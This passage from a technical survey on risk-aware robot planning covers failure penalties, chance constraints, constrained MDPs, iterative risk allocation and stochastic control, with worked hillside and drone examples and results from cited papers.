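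Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) encounter a similar loop in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs*. They also rank objectives in strict order, but they measure some of them by the worst single event on the path instead of by a sum. Going in circles doesn't raise that maximum, so the robot may never reach the goal. They solve this by limiting the number of steps. Their measure is meant for systems where even one hazardous transition may be unacceptable, and it can differ a lot from the failure probability. If each step's cost is its chance of a fall, a path of fifty 1% steps scores better than the ledge, which has four steps of 2.06%, yet the robot would fall on 39% of its trips along the fifty-step path.

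### How large a penalty has to be

If the penalty for failure is too small, a planner can rate a safe policy and a much riskier one equally. In another example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, and the other costs 1 and reaches it half the time. With a penalty of D = 4, the second action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the planner is indifferent between the two. Any higher penalty makes it choose the safe action.

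The threshold here is the extra cost of the safer policy divided by the goal probability it gains, 2/0.5 = 4. The same division gives the 101 minutes on the hillside. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that fix one action per state, so there is a largest threshold, and any penalty above it selects a policy with the highest goal probability. Kolobov and colleagues prove the stronger result that, beyond some finite penalty, the finite-penalty and infinite-penalty criteria have exactly the same optimal policies.

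That seems too strong when two policies tie on goal probability. Suppose that a robot is looking for a lost tool and has two ways of searching:

- Search everywhere at once, which takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time.
- Take one minute to pick a patch of ground. Half the time it is an easy patch, which takes one more minute and succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is a hard one, which takes 30 more minutes and succeeds 10% of the time.

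Both searches succeed with probability 0.5. Successful runs of the patch search average 4.9 minutes, because nine in ten of them had an easy patch, so the planner chooses the patch search under the infinite-penalty criterion. Over all runs, the patch search averages 16.5 minutes. With a finite penalty D, large enough to make the hard patch worth trying, the expected time plus penalty is 16.5 + 0.5D for the patch search and 10 + 0.5D for the full search, so the planner chooses the full search however large D gets. The choices differ because only the finite-penalty criterion counts the minutes that the robot spends on runs that fail.

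*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) uses a criterion called minimum cost given maximum probability, which also puts the chance of reaching the goal first but breaks ties by the average cost of all runs, including failed ones. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that a give-up action ends a run, and stops its costs, once the goal is out of reach. This criterion would choose the full search, as would a very large penalty for failure. Averaging over all runs seems the better tie-breaker for most robots, because a failed search also uses the battery.

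In practice, planning with a large finite penalty has been faster than planning with an infinite one. Kolobov and colleagues compared the two on 21 competition problems, six from Exploding Blocks World and 15 from the Drive domain. They examined each problem to look for a finite penalty that was easy to justify. A penalty of D = 500 gave a policy that was optimal under both criteria on every problem, and solving the finite version was at least ten times faster.

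The gap was widest when the robot could avoid every dead end. The correct probability of reaching the goal is then 1 in every state the robot should visit. On a problem with no dead ends, the planner's initial estimate is already correct, but the planner has to build a graph of every action in every state the robot can reach to confirm it. An ordinary SSP algorithm avoids that work by assuming that some route is certain to reach the goal.

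They also checked whether setting D to only 500 might have kept solution times short, since a program that adds one unit per update would need D updates to give a dead end its full penalty. Raising D to 500 million changed the solution time by no more than a factor of 1.5. Their program used heuristics that recognised most dead ends and assigned them the penalty D immediately. Turning these heuristics off increased solution times by orders of magnitude. They knew of no principled way to choose D, and two domains are not much evidence that a guess will usually be high enough.

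### Should a catastrophe have a price?

The main attraction of a planner that puts goal probability first is that nobody has to put a number on disaster. People who disagree widely about the penalty D may still agree that it is very large. An owner who sets D at 10,000 minutes and one who sets it at 10 million would both send the robot by road, so they don't need to agree on a value. A penalty in minutes is also awkward when the person who gets hurt is not the person who saves the time. If the robot might fall on a walker below, using D means letting the owner's saved minutes offset the walker's injury.

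The problem with strict priority is that it accepts any delay for any increase in the chance of success, however small. If the hillside had a fourth route that took ten hours and had a 0.099% chance of a fall, compared with the road's 0.1%, strict priority would choose it. This route would prevent one fall per 100,000 crossings but add 588 minutes to each crossing, or about 112 years of robot time per fall prevented. Anyone who objects to that choice is setting a limit on the delay they would accept to prevent a fall, even if they would rather not name a figure.

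The difference between 0.1% and 0.099% is also far smaller than the error in most estimates of slip. Two routes hardly ever have exactly the same estimated probability, so the second criterion rarely affects the choice, and noise in the estimates can determine whether the robot takes a 12-minute trip or a ten-hour one.

The criterion puts success first, which is not always safest. Climbers who valued survival above everything else would stay at home. Staying at home gives them no chance of reaching the summit, so the criterion ranks it below an ascent that kills them 99 times in 100 and otherwise succeeds. The criterion works as a safety rule only when all failures are about equally bad. If a robot can park safely without reaching its goal, its planner needs to separate the probability of entering a hazard state from the probability of missing the goal.

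The best argument for a fixed penalty on failure is that it treats all decisions alike. Choosing the road over the ledge prevents one fall for every 101 minutes spent, while the fourth route prevents one for every 59 million. An owner with limited time to spend on safety should choose the first kind of prevention, and applying the same penalty everywhere does this automatically. Other people can also inspect and challenge a stated penalty. The argument seems convincing for a robot that endangers only itself, because the owner knows roughly what a replacement costs. It is less convincing when bystanders are at risk, because the dispute is then mostly about who gets to set the penalty.

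### Criteria in between

Some later criteria rank success above cost but limit how much extra cost the robot will accept to make success more likely. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, give each run a utility that falls as its cost rises, plus a fixed bonus K for reaching the goal. The bonus is larger than the range of the cost utility, so any run that reaches the goal beats any run that doesn't. But a policy can lead to many different runs, some of which fail, so a fast policy may still beat a slightly safer one. If the cost utility lies between 0 and 1, the planner will accept a lower goal probability only if it is more than K/(1 + K) times the higher one. With K = 9, it never gives up more than a tenth of the best available goal probability.

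Their exact algorithm uses an exponential cost utility. On the hillside, if this part of the utility shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.1) per minute and K = 2, the ledge scores 0.92 × (0.670 + 2) = 2.46 and the road 0.999 × (0.301 + 2) = 2.30, so the robot takes the ledge. But if it has already lost more than about seven minutes on the way there, it takes the road, because less of the speed bonus remains. Freire and colleagues prove that beyond some accumulated cost the best policy always maximises goal probability. The planner therefore has to track the accumulated cost as well as the state, which can take a lot of memory. An owner with a deadline might also want the opposite, a robot that takes more risks when it is late.

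Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, considers policies that maximise goal probability too conservative and instead allows failure up to a chosen probability. He tested this on a simulated robot steering around two obstacles, with a random error of up to 15 degrees in each turn and a permitted failure probability of 5%. Over 100,000 runs, the two policies that put goal probability first collided 9 and 12 times, and their successful runs had an average cost of 19.3. The two policies that allowed more failure lowered this cost to 16.1 but collided about 3,000 times each. They more often passed to the left of the first obstacle, where the path was shorter but the gap was riskier.

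Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for a collision. The relaxed policies save about 3.2 units per successful run and add about 3 collisions per 100 runs, so they break even at a penalty of roughly 108 units per collision, or the cost of five or six cautious runs. That penalty might be reasonable for a bumper tapping a wall, but it would be far too low for a drone.

Otsubo also raised the cost of each step after a collision with the wall from 1 unit to 100. The relaxed policy that counted the cost of failed runs then stopped hitting the wall.

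Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, also object that existing criteria don't let a human operator directly control the trade-off between safety and efficiency. They minimise the cost of successful runs while guaranteeing a minimum chance of reaching the goal. On the hillside, an operator who demanded a 98% chance would rule out the ledge. The robot would then take the bank, the quicker of the two remaining routes, which it would not choose under any penalty for failure.

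## Setting a limit on the probability of failure

A chance constraint requires the probability of failure over the whole task to stay at or below a risk bound Δ. If an operator demands a 98% chance of arriving, Δ is 2%. The planner then minimises the expected cost among the policies that meet the bound. Space missions already use such limits. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct the trajectory by checking the probability of a safe landing against a threshold of 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, according to Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*. They add that the people responsible for a mission usually want an explicit limit on failure, which a penalty doesn't give them.

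On the hillside, a planner with this bound chooses the bank. The road takes one minute longer but has a twentieth of the risk, so it would be the better choice under any realistic penalty for a fall. However, a planner with a fixed bound doesn't take extra time to reduce the risk further once it has met the bound. If the operator lowered Δ to 1.9%, the robot would take the road.

### What the limit covers

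*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) contrasts a limit on the whole mission with a separate limit at each time step. Each step on the ledge has a 2.06% chance of a fall, so a per-step limit of 2.1% would allow the ledge despite its total risk of 8%. It would also allow fifty steps at 2% each, a total risk of 64%. The same limit would forbid a route whose only danger was one plank with a 3% risk, even though that route is much safer than the ledge.

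Per-step limits are still useful for a controller that runs indefinitely. Under mild assumptions, its probability of never failing is zero, so no policy could meet a limit on the whole run. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, but argue that a guarantee on the whole run is generally more meaningful for a task with an end.

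A limit on an expected total, such as the number of failures per run, also differs from a limit on the probability of failure. Suppose a cleaning robot bumps into furniture in 1% of its runs, but five times in each of those runs. The chance of a bump in a run is only 1%, but the robot averages 0.05 bumps per run, which breaks a limit of 0.02. The two measures agree if the first failure ends the run, because no run can then contain more than one.

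### Constrained MDPs and the linear program

A constrained MDP is an MDP with limits on one or more expected totals besides the cost that the planner minimises. The standard way to solve one is to change the unknowns. The planner no longer asks which action to take in each state. It asks how often the robot will take each action there. The occupancy measure x(s, a) is the expected number of times during a task that the robot takes action a in state s. If a failure ends the task, then

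- expected cost = Σ x(s, a) · C(s, a)
- failure probability = Σ x(s, a) · h(s, a), where h(s, a) is the chance that the action leads straight to a hazard state

Both sums run over all states and actions. The numbers also have to balance, because the robot can leave a state only as often as it enters it. For every state s′ in which the task continues,

Σ x(s′, a) = start(s′) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · x(s, a)

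where start(s′) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for any other. Every line is linear in x, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. To get a policy from the answer, the planner divides x(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of choosing action a there.

The hillside problem has a single decision, so the only unknowns are the shares of crossings by ledge, bank and road. The program minimises 4·ledge + 11·bank + 12·road, subject to the shares adding up to 1 and to 0.08·ledge + 0.02·bank + 0.001·road ≤ 0.02. The solution is again 24% ledge and 76% road, with an average time of 10.1 minutes and a risk of exactly 2%.

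The random choice arises because a linear program that has an optimum has one at a corner of the permitted region. At a corner, the number of unknowns above zero is at most the number of balance equations plus active limits. Without a risk limit, there is one equation per state, so the robot needs only one action in each state it visits. The risk limit allows one more unknown above zero, so in one state the robot may have to choose randomly between two actions. Preventing this requires variables restricted to 0 or 1, which usually make the problem much harder to solve.

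### Would anyone accept the lottery?

Over 1,000 crossings, the lottery saves about 15 hours compared with the bank, and either plan leads to about 20 falls. The owner of a large fleet could get the same result without drawing lots by sending 24 of every 100 robots along the ledge and the other 76 by road. If Δ is meant to control the fleet's losses, mixing the routes this way is hard to object to.

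For a single crossing, though, the 2% describes the risk only until the draw. If the draw selects the ledge, the robot takes a route with four times the permitted risk even though a safer one is open. After a fall, the 2% average would be hard to defend to an investigator. The lottery also changes who is at risk. Someone standing below the ledge faces a 1.9% chance that the robot falls there, and would face none if the robot always took the bank.

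So the lottery seems reasonable where crossings are frequent and failures cost only money. An operator who has promised a limit on every crossing needs that limit to hold after the draw as well as before it, which adds 0.9 minutes per crossing on the hillside.

### Finding a price for failure

Dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, needs costs that add up along the path, but the probability of failing at least once does not add up. By Boole's inequality, also called the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Ono and colleagues therefore replace the probability of failure with the sum of the probabilities of being in a forbidden region at each step, and require this sum to be at most Δ. Any policy that meets this limit also meets the original constraint, because the sum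 is never less than the true probability of failure.

The overstatement is usually small when each failure is a separate event. On the ledge, the sum is 8.24% and the true risk is 7.99%. Ono and colleagues cite a result that the error is of the order of Δ² if failures at different steps are independent. The overstatement can be much larger when the robot stays in a forbidden region for several steps. A 1% chance of drifting into a soft patch and spending five steps there adds 5 percentage points to the sum.

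Next, they introduce a multiplier λ, which penalizes every step in a forbidden region. It works like a failure penalty, except that the algorithm searches for its value and the operator only has to supply Δ.

1. Solve the problem with λ = 0. If the cheapest policy already meets the bound, stop.
2. Find the lowest risk that any policy can achieve. If even that is above Δ, the problem has no solution.
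3. Otherwise pick a value of λ, find the best policy by dynamic programming, and compute its risk.
4. Raise λ if the risk is above Δ and lower it if the risk is below. Repeat until the highest λ known to be too low and the lowest known to be high enough are sufficiently close, then return the policy for the latter.

The last step is to find the λ at which risk minus Δ is zero. Ono and colleagues use Brent's method, a standard root-finding technique that is at least as fast as repeatedly halving the interval. Their searches typically took 10 to 30 rounds.

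### The duality gap

On the hillside, this algorithm returns the road. As with a failure penalty, the best route for a given λ switches from the ledge to the road at λ = 101.3 minutes, so the computed risk drops from 8% to 0.1%. The bank is not the best route for any λ, although it would meet the bound and take a minute less than the road.

The theory behind the method explains what went wrong. For each λ, define

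q(λ) = min over policies of [ cost + λ · risk ] − λ · Δ

A policy that meets the bound has a risk of at most Δ, so its cost plus λ · (risk − Δ) is no more than its cost alone. Therefore, q(λ) can never exceed the cost of the best permitted policy. On the hillside, q peaks at λ = 101.3, where it equals 4 + (0.08 − 0.02) × 101.3 = 10.08 minutes. The best permitted single route takes 11 minutes, and the difference of 0.92 minutes is the duality gap. The lottery also averages 10.08 minutes, so allowing a random choice closes the gap.

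A planner can use the same quantities to bound the returned policy's excess cost without knowing the best policy. The policy's cost exceeds the optimum by at most λ · (Δ − risk), which for the road is 101.3 × 0.019 = 1.92 minutes. The actual loss is one minute compared with the bank, or 1.92 minutes compared with the lottery.

### Tests on obstacles and on Mars terrain

Ono and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a simulated vehicle moving among obstacles on a 100-by-100 grid for 50 steps. In one layout, the planned path went through a narrow gap when the bound was 10%, and through a wider one when it was 1% or 0.1%. On another map, they simulated each policy 10,000 times to compare its actual failure rate with the bound.

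| | Δ = 10% | Δ = 1% | Δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk computed with the union bound | 8.70% | 0.95% | 0.09% |
| Failures in simulation | 8.05% | 0.81% | 0.06% |

The computed risk is below Δ because of the duality gap and the early end to the search. The simulated failure rate is lower still because of the union bound. At Δ = 10%, the gap and the early stop account for two thirds of the unused risk. The simulations support the claim that the method leaves little of the permitted risk unused, but the failure rate for Δ = 0.1% is based on about six failures. A policy with a true risk of 0.1% would produce six or fewer about 13% of the time, so the assurance that the policy meets this limit comes mostly from the mathematics.

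The larger test was a simulated Mars landing in three stages, each with a correction and a random error. The first correction could move the predicted landing point by up to 3,000 metres, the second by 20 and the third by 6. The map covered 2 km by 2 km of real terrain at one-metre resolution, giving four million states per stage. Rocks and steep slopes were forbidden, and the objective was to minimise the distance the rover would have to drive to visit a set number of the nine science targets.

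| Risk bound Δ | Aim point | Expected drive | Computed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Near target D | 637.8 m | 0.990% |
| 0.1% | Near target E | 644.8 m | 0.016% |
| 0.01% | Near target E, slightly moved | 645.5 m | 0.0094% |

With the bound at 0.1%, the plan used less than a sixth of the risk it was allowed. When λ reached about 800, the best aim point jumped from D to E, which had fewer obstacles around it, and the risk fell from above 0.1% to well below it. The jump from the ledge to the road was of the same kind. Here it hardly mattered, because the loss can be at most λ · (Δ − risk), which is 0.67 metres of driving. In a simplified version with only the first stage, Ono and colleagues could check every aim point directly. Over 100 random sets of targets, the loss always stayed within its limit and was exactly zero in 24.

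At the 1% bound, λ was 725 metres, which in effect equates a failed landing with 725 metres of driving. A mission team would surely reject that trade-off if it were stated explicitly. Tightening the bound to 0.1% removed 98% of the computed risk and added 7 metres to the drive. A planner that reported only that it had met the 1% bound would not have shown how little extra driving this reduction required.

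### Risk already spent

A bound on the whole task limits the probability of failure as calculated at the start, and a robot that replans along the way can easily exceed it. Suppose the hillside robot has to cross and return, with Δ = 2% for the round trip. If it takes the bank, survives, and plans the return with a new 2% limit, it takes the bank again, and the risk of the round trip is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%.

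If the first leg has risk p, the return leg can have a risk of at most (Δ − p)/(1 − p) without exceeding the bound. This limit is zero after taking the bank, which rules out even the road for the return. After taking the road, the limit is 1.9%, slightly below the risk of the bank. Without a lottery, the only permitted plan is therefore to take the road both ways, with a total risk of 0.2%.

Under a limit on the probability of failure, the robot's return route can depend on how it came. The operator promised the limit before the start, and the runs that ended with a fall on the bank have already used it up. This can look strange halfway through, because a robot that has survived the bank faces the same dangers on the way back as one that came by road. With a fixed failure penalty, both would choose the same return route.

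The remaining allowance can also differ between branches. Suppose the bank's 2% is an average over days when the ground is firm and days when it is loose. The ground is firm on 80% of days, with a 0.5% chance of a fall, and loose on the other 20%, with an 8% chance. A policy of always crossing meets a 2% bound on average, but a robot that sees loose ground and replans with Δ = 2% will refuse to cross, even though the original plan was to cross. To stay consistent with that plan, the robot can store the conditional risk that the plan assigned to each branch, or keep λ fixed so that preventing a failure has the same value on every branch.

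*Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, by Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, solves a related problem in which the budget is a limit on cost. The policy maximises the probability of finishing within that limit, and its actions depend on both the state and the remaining budget. It can take bigger risks early, when most of the budget is left, and should avoid them close to the limit. In the paper's example, one state has a 30.6% chance of success with five units left and 16.7% with four. A robot can measure the time or fuel it has used, but not how much of a risk budget it has used, because at any moment it has either fallen or not. The planner has to calculate that amount.

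### Doing without the union bound

Wang and Gros show why an exact limit doesn't fit ordinary dynamic programming. The limit acts like a penalty that is zero up to Δ and infinite above it. Suppose Δ is 2% and a policy leads to two equally likely branches, with risks of 1% and 3%. The overall risk is 2%, which meets the limit, but evaluating the branches separately gives the second an infinite penalty. A linear penalty avoids the problem because the average of λ × 1% and λ × 3% is λ × 2%, the same as the penalty on the overall risk.

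Wang and Gros get an exact solution by expanding the state to include the probability of being at each location without having failed yet. The state then includes a function over all locations, which requires much more computation. They worked through a two-step example in one dimension and left a practical implementation for future work.

In 2023, Schmid and colleagues found that a planner can track safety with a single bit, which starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 at the first violation. The bit's expected final value is the probability of staying safe, and the planner gives a reward of λ to runs that end with the bit still at 1. A five-step visit to the soft patch therefore counts as one violation. They search for λ by repeatedly halving the search interval, then choose randomly between the policies on either side of it. They also prove that choosing randomly between at most two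 deterministic policies, once before the start, is optimal.

Two months later, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, replaced the search with two linear programs. The first finds the best λ and the second the value of each state at that λ. If several policies tie, the planner takes the cheapest, with success probability v₁, and the safest, with v₂. If the cheapest falls short of the required success probability, 1 − Δ, the planner draws the safest with probability

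(1 − Δ − v₁) / (v₂ − v₁)

On the hillside this is (0.98 − 0.92)/(0.999 − 0.92), or 76% for the road, as before.

In one test, a simulated robot had to stay out of forbidden areas for 15 steps with a probability of at least 90%. The safest policy had a 94.7% probability of doing so, at a cost of 11.87. The lowest-cost policy that met the requirement had a probability of exactly 90% and a cost of only 3.63. These figures come from a model that divided the area into 121 cells. In 10,000 simulations with continuous motion, the same lowest-cost policy stayed safe in 86.35% of runs, below the required 90%. The method is exact for the grid, but not for a robot that moves continuously. A coarse grid can underestimate or overestimate the risk, whereas the union bound errs on the safe side.

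*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this kind of error for a related method. On a regular grid, the largest possible loss of safety is proportional to the cell size and grows with the number of steps. A planner can compensate by requiring a higher success probability on the grid. Smaller cells also reduce the possible loss, but using them takes much more computation because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

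### Policies that fail on purpose

Once the single bit is 0, no later action can change it, so the policy minimises cost alone. If the run continues after a failure, a delivery robot that has scraped one parked car may scrape another if that lowers the cost. The union bound is looser, but it counts every further step in a forbidden region, so it still discourages later collisions. A separate limit on the expected number of collisions would also discourage them.

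A policy may even have the robot fail on purpose from the start. In a small example from the 2026 paper, a robot can do nothing, which has zero cost and always fails, or act, which has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The required success probability is 25%. Always acting would succeed 50% of the time, so the policy with the lowest expected cost acts half the time and does nothing otherwise.

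Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour on four simulated obstacle courses. The robot had to reach a target within 15 steps with a probability of about 60%, using as little commanded speed as possible. Under the standard constraint, the robot stayed near the start in most failed runs, because standing still saved energy and the constraint allowed 40% of runs to fail.

Their remedy is to count only the cost of successful runs, because how much battery a quadcopter used doesn't matter if it crashed. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram had earlier done something similar for a Mars rover in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach to the Architectural Analysis*, averaging the cost only over outcomes outside the failure set. But if failed runs are left out, the planner can lower its average cost by making its highest-cost runs fail. Schmid and colleagues therefore let the planner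 leave any run out of the cost, but a run it leaves out no longer counts towards the 60% either, so failing on purpose gains nothing. This makes the planning problem larger, because the state has to include the cost so far.

| Course | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
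| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

In 1,000 simulations per policy, the new constraint reduced the average cost of successful runs by between 1% and 24%. It also changed how runs failed. Most failures under the standard constraint were robots that hadn't gone anywhere, whereas under the new one robots made a real attempt and failed mostly because of risky manoeuvres close to obstacles. Whether this is an improvement depends on the consequences of failure. If hitting an obstacle is the catastrophe, the new policies probably cause more catastrophes at the same nominal success rate.

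### Separating the goal from the hazard

If a planner tracks only the probability of success, staying at home and hitting a wall both count as failures. It can instead track the probability of reaching the goal and the probability of entering a hazard separately. The remaining probability covers runs that end safely without reaching the goal. For each limit on the hazard probability, the planner finds the highest achievable goal probability. These pairs form a Pareto curve, where no policy can improve one probability without worsening the other. The planner can trace the curve with the same linear program, or by maximising goal probability minus λ times hazard probability for many values of λ.

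Suppose that the road and the ledge are closed, and that the robot can inspect the bank before deciding whether to cross. With the firm and loose ground described above, the corners of the curve are:

| Policy | Goal probability | Hazard probability | Extra arrivals per extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0% | 0% | |
| Cross only on firm ground | 79.6% | 0.4% | 199 |
| Always cross | 98% | 2% | 11.5 |

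A lottery between the policies at two neighboring corners gives a point on the straight line between them. With a hazard limit of 1%, for example, the robot would cross on 37.5% of loose days and reach the goal 86.5% of the time.

Schmid and colleagues plotted a similar curve of cost against success probability for the course with a slit. Under the standard constraint, the average cost rose linearly with the required success probability, but the cost of a successful run stayed the same because the higher requirement only reduced the number of robots that stayed at the start. With the new criterion, raising λ from 14 to 20 increased the success rate from 46% to 96% and the cost of a successful run from 12.41 to 16.99, as the robot switched from the slit to the longer way round.

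On the bank, the bend in the curve at 0.4% is more useful to an operator than a limit picked in advance. The operator gets 199 deliveries for each robot lost up to that point, but only 11.5 beyond it. Crossing on loose ground therefore makes sense only if a robot is worth less than about a dozen deliveries.

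## Keeping a safe margin in continuous motion

A grid fine enough to capture small risks soon has too many cells, especially when each state includes velocity as well as position. Many planners for drones, submarines and spacecraft therefore treat position and velocity as continuous. They turn the limit on the probability of failure into a distance that the planned path must keep from every obstacle.

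### How small disturbances add up

Take a drone that flies past a wall. The planner's model advances in steps of one second:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k)

Here x lists the drone's position and velocity, u is the command, and w is a random disturbance such as a gust. The matrix A describes how the drone would move without a command, and B describes what the command adds. If the disturbances are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve, then so does the state. The planner needs only the mean, which is the planned path, and the covariance Σ, a matrix that records how widely the state spreads around the mean in each direction. The covariance follows

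Σ(k+1) = A·Σ(k)·Aᵀ + W

where W is the covariance of one disturbance. Neither the path nor the command appears in this formula, so the planner can compute the spread before it chooses a path.

Velocity errors are the worst kind because they keep moving the drone off course after the gust has passed. If each gust changes the drone's sideways velocity by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, its position has a standard deviation of 0.27 m after five seconds and 0.84 m after ten. The error grows more slowly when gusts only shift the position. With a standard deviation of 0.173 m per gust, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to 0.3 m² over ten gusts, which gives a standard deviation of 0.55 m.

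### From a probability to a distance

Only the error at right angles to the wall matters. If its standard deviation is σ and the path runs at a distance d from the wall, the chance that the drone is beyond the wall at that moment is 1 − Φ(d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. To keep this chance at or below δ, the path needs a margin of

d = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) · σ

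The planner moves every wall inwards by its margin and then plans as if there were no noise, a method known as constraint tightening. With Gaussian noise, the margin is 2.33σ for a risk of 1%, 3.09σ for 0.1% and 3.72σ for 0.01%, so cutting the risk by a factor of 100 widens the margin by only 60%.

### Why feedback narrows the margin

A drone that measures its position can correct its errors before they accumulate. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, use the command

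u = ū + K·(x − x̄)

which is the planned command ū plus a correction proportional to the deviation from the planned state x̄. In the covariance formula, A + BK then replaces A. Suppose the correction removes half of the drone's offset at each step. The variance after a step is a quarter of the old variance plus the gust's 0.03 m², and it settles at 0.04 m², or a standard deviation of 0.2 m.

A planner that leaves feedback out of its model leaves room for drift that the drone will correct. It would need a margin of 1.69 m for a risk of 0.1% at the tenth step, compared with 0.62 m if it included the feedback. A gap with a wall on either side would have to be 3.4 m wide instead of 1.2 m, so the planner might reject a gap that the drone could fly through safely.

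The formula assumes that the motors can deliver any correction, but a large enough error requires more than they can produce. Ono, Williams and Blackmore count a saturated motor as a failure and reserve part of the permitted risk for it. They also assume that disturbances have the same size whatever the vehicle's state, which they consider reasonable for wind turbulence. This assumption would be poor for a rover on a slope, where slip depends on the ground.

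### Moving risk to where the path is tight

Suppose the drone must pass the wall in ten steps with a total risk of at most 1%, and two of the steps go through a tight spot. By the union bound, the plan meets this limit if the ten separate risks add up to at most 1%. An equal split gives each step 0.1% and requires a margin of 0.62 m. But the path stays further from the wall in the open, so those steps leave most of their allowance unused. If the two tight steps get 0.49% each, they need a margin of only 0.52 m. The other eight split the remaining 0.02% equally and need a margin of 0.81 m, which they have room for.

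Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, compare this to a racing driver who cuts close to the wall at a corner, where it saves time, and stays away from it on the straight. Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, finds a good split as follows:

1. Divide the risk bound Δ equally among the steps.
2. Compute the margins and plan the best path that respects them.
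3. Wherever the path doesn't touch its margin, lower that step's allowance towards the risk that the path actually runs there.
4. Share the freed risk equally among the steps where the path does touch its margin.
5. Plan again, and repeat until the cost stops improving.

Each round leaves a fraction α of any unused risk allowance in place. If the drone stays at least a metre from the wall in the open, its actual risk there is almost zero. With α = 0.3, the first round lowers the allowance for each open step from 0.1% to 0.03% and raises it for each tight step to 0.38%, which cuts the margin at the tight steps from 0.62 to 0.53 m. The second round raises the allowance for each tight step to 0.46% and cuts the margin there to 0.52 m.

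The cost can't rise from one round to the next, because lowering an unused allowance leaves the current path available and raising the others only adds options. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, also from 2008, Ono and Williams prove that finding the best split is a convex problem if the model is linear, the noise is Gaussian, the permitted region and the cost are convex, and Δ is at most 50%. A search therefore can't get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best solution. Their algorithm can still stop too early, because it ends once the path touches its margin at every step. Moving risk from a step where 10 cm less margin saves a second to one where it saves a minute might still save time.

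In practice the loss seems small. Ono and Williams compared their algorithm with two versions of the subgradient method, a standard search method, on 237 random problems. The average cost was 0.09, and their algorithm's cost was never more than 0.01 worse than the better of the two versions. It took 0.33 seconds, while the subgradient versions took 26 or more.

They also planned the depth of a simulated survey submarine over the real seafloor of Monterey Bay. The submarine had to travel as low as possible for 20 steps of five seconds, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom. They checked each plan with 100,000 simulated runs.

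| Method | Average altitude | Failures | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation (older, very cautious) | 99.3 m | Below 0.001% | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 m | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
| Planning against 20 sampled disturbances | 51.1 m | 8.5% | 481 s |

The older method used almost none of the permitted risk and kept the submarine nearly twice as high. Iterative risk allocation also left some risk unused, probably because of the union bound. The sampling method flew lowest but exceeded the risk limit, and it took almost five times as long to plan the dive as the dive would last.

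### Choosing the corrections along with the path

So far the strength of the corrections, K, has been fixed in advance. Stronger corrections can narrow the spread but use more fuel, so they may be worth using only near obstacles. Covariance steering chooses the planned commands and the corrections together, so that both the mean and the covariance of the state reach specified targets.

Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, combine covariance steering with iterative risk allocation. Each margin is the product of Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), which depends on the allocation, and σ, which depends on K, so choosing the allocation and K together is hard. They therefore fix the allocation, solve for the path and the corrections with a standard convex solver, adjust the allocation, and solve again. Their solutions tend to leave the final spread as wide as the constraints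 allow, because narrowing it would take more control effort. They test the method on a 300 kg spacecraft that has to dock with another while staying within its line of sight.

Spacecraft suit this approach because a team on the ground can do the heavy computation. In *Chance-Constrained Control for Safe Spacecraft Autonomy*, Oguri (2024) proposes computing the planned manoeuvres and the correction rules on the ground and uploading them occasionally. The spacecraft then calculates each manoeuvre from its latest position estimate. The noise model includes action noise that grows with the action, because a longer burn has a larger error in size and direction. The plan minimises the 99th percentile of fuel use instead of the average, which makes sense for a craft that can't refuel.

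### When no plan meets the limit

Model predictive control (MPC), also called receding-horizon control, replans after every action, as online tree search does. Stochastic MPC adds a limit on the probability of failure. A common problem is that the robot can reach a state from which no plan meets the limit.

Suppose a gust has pushed the drone to within 0.3 m of the wall, and it can move at most 0.2 m sideways per step, so it can aim for a distance of at most 0.5 m. It has just measured its position, so only the next gust matters, with a standard deviation of 0.173 m. Keeping the risk to 0.1% would require aiming for 0.535 m, and the risk at 0.5 m is 0.19%. The solver therefore finds no solution, although the drone hasn't hit anything and should clearly move as far from the wall as it can. If the path runs exactly along its 0.62 m margin, the solver fails this way at about one step in 13.

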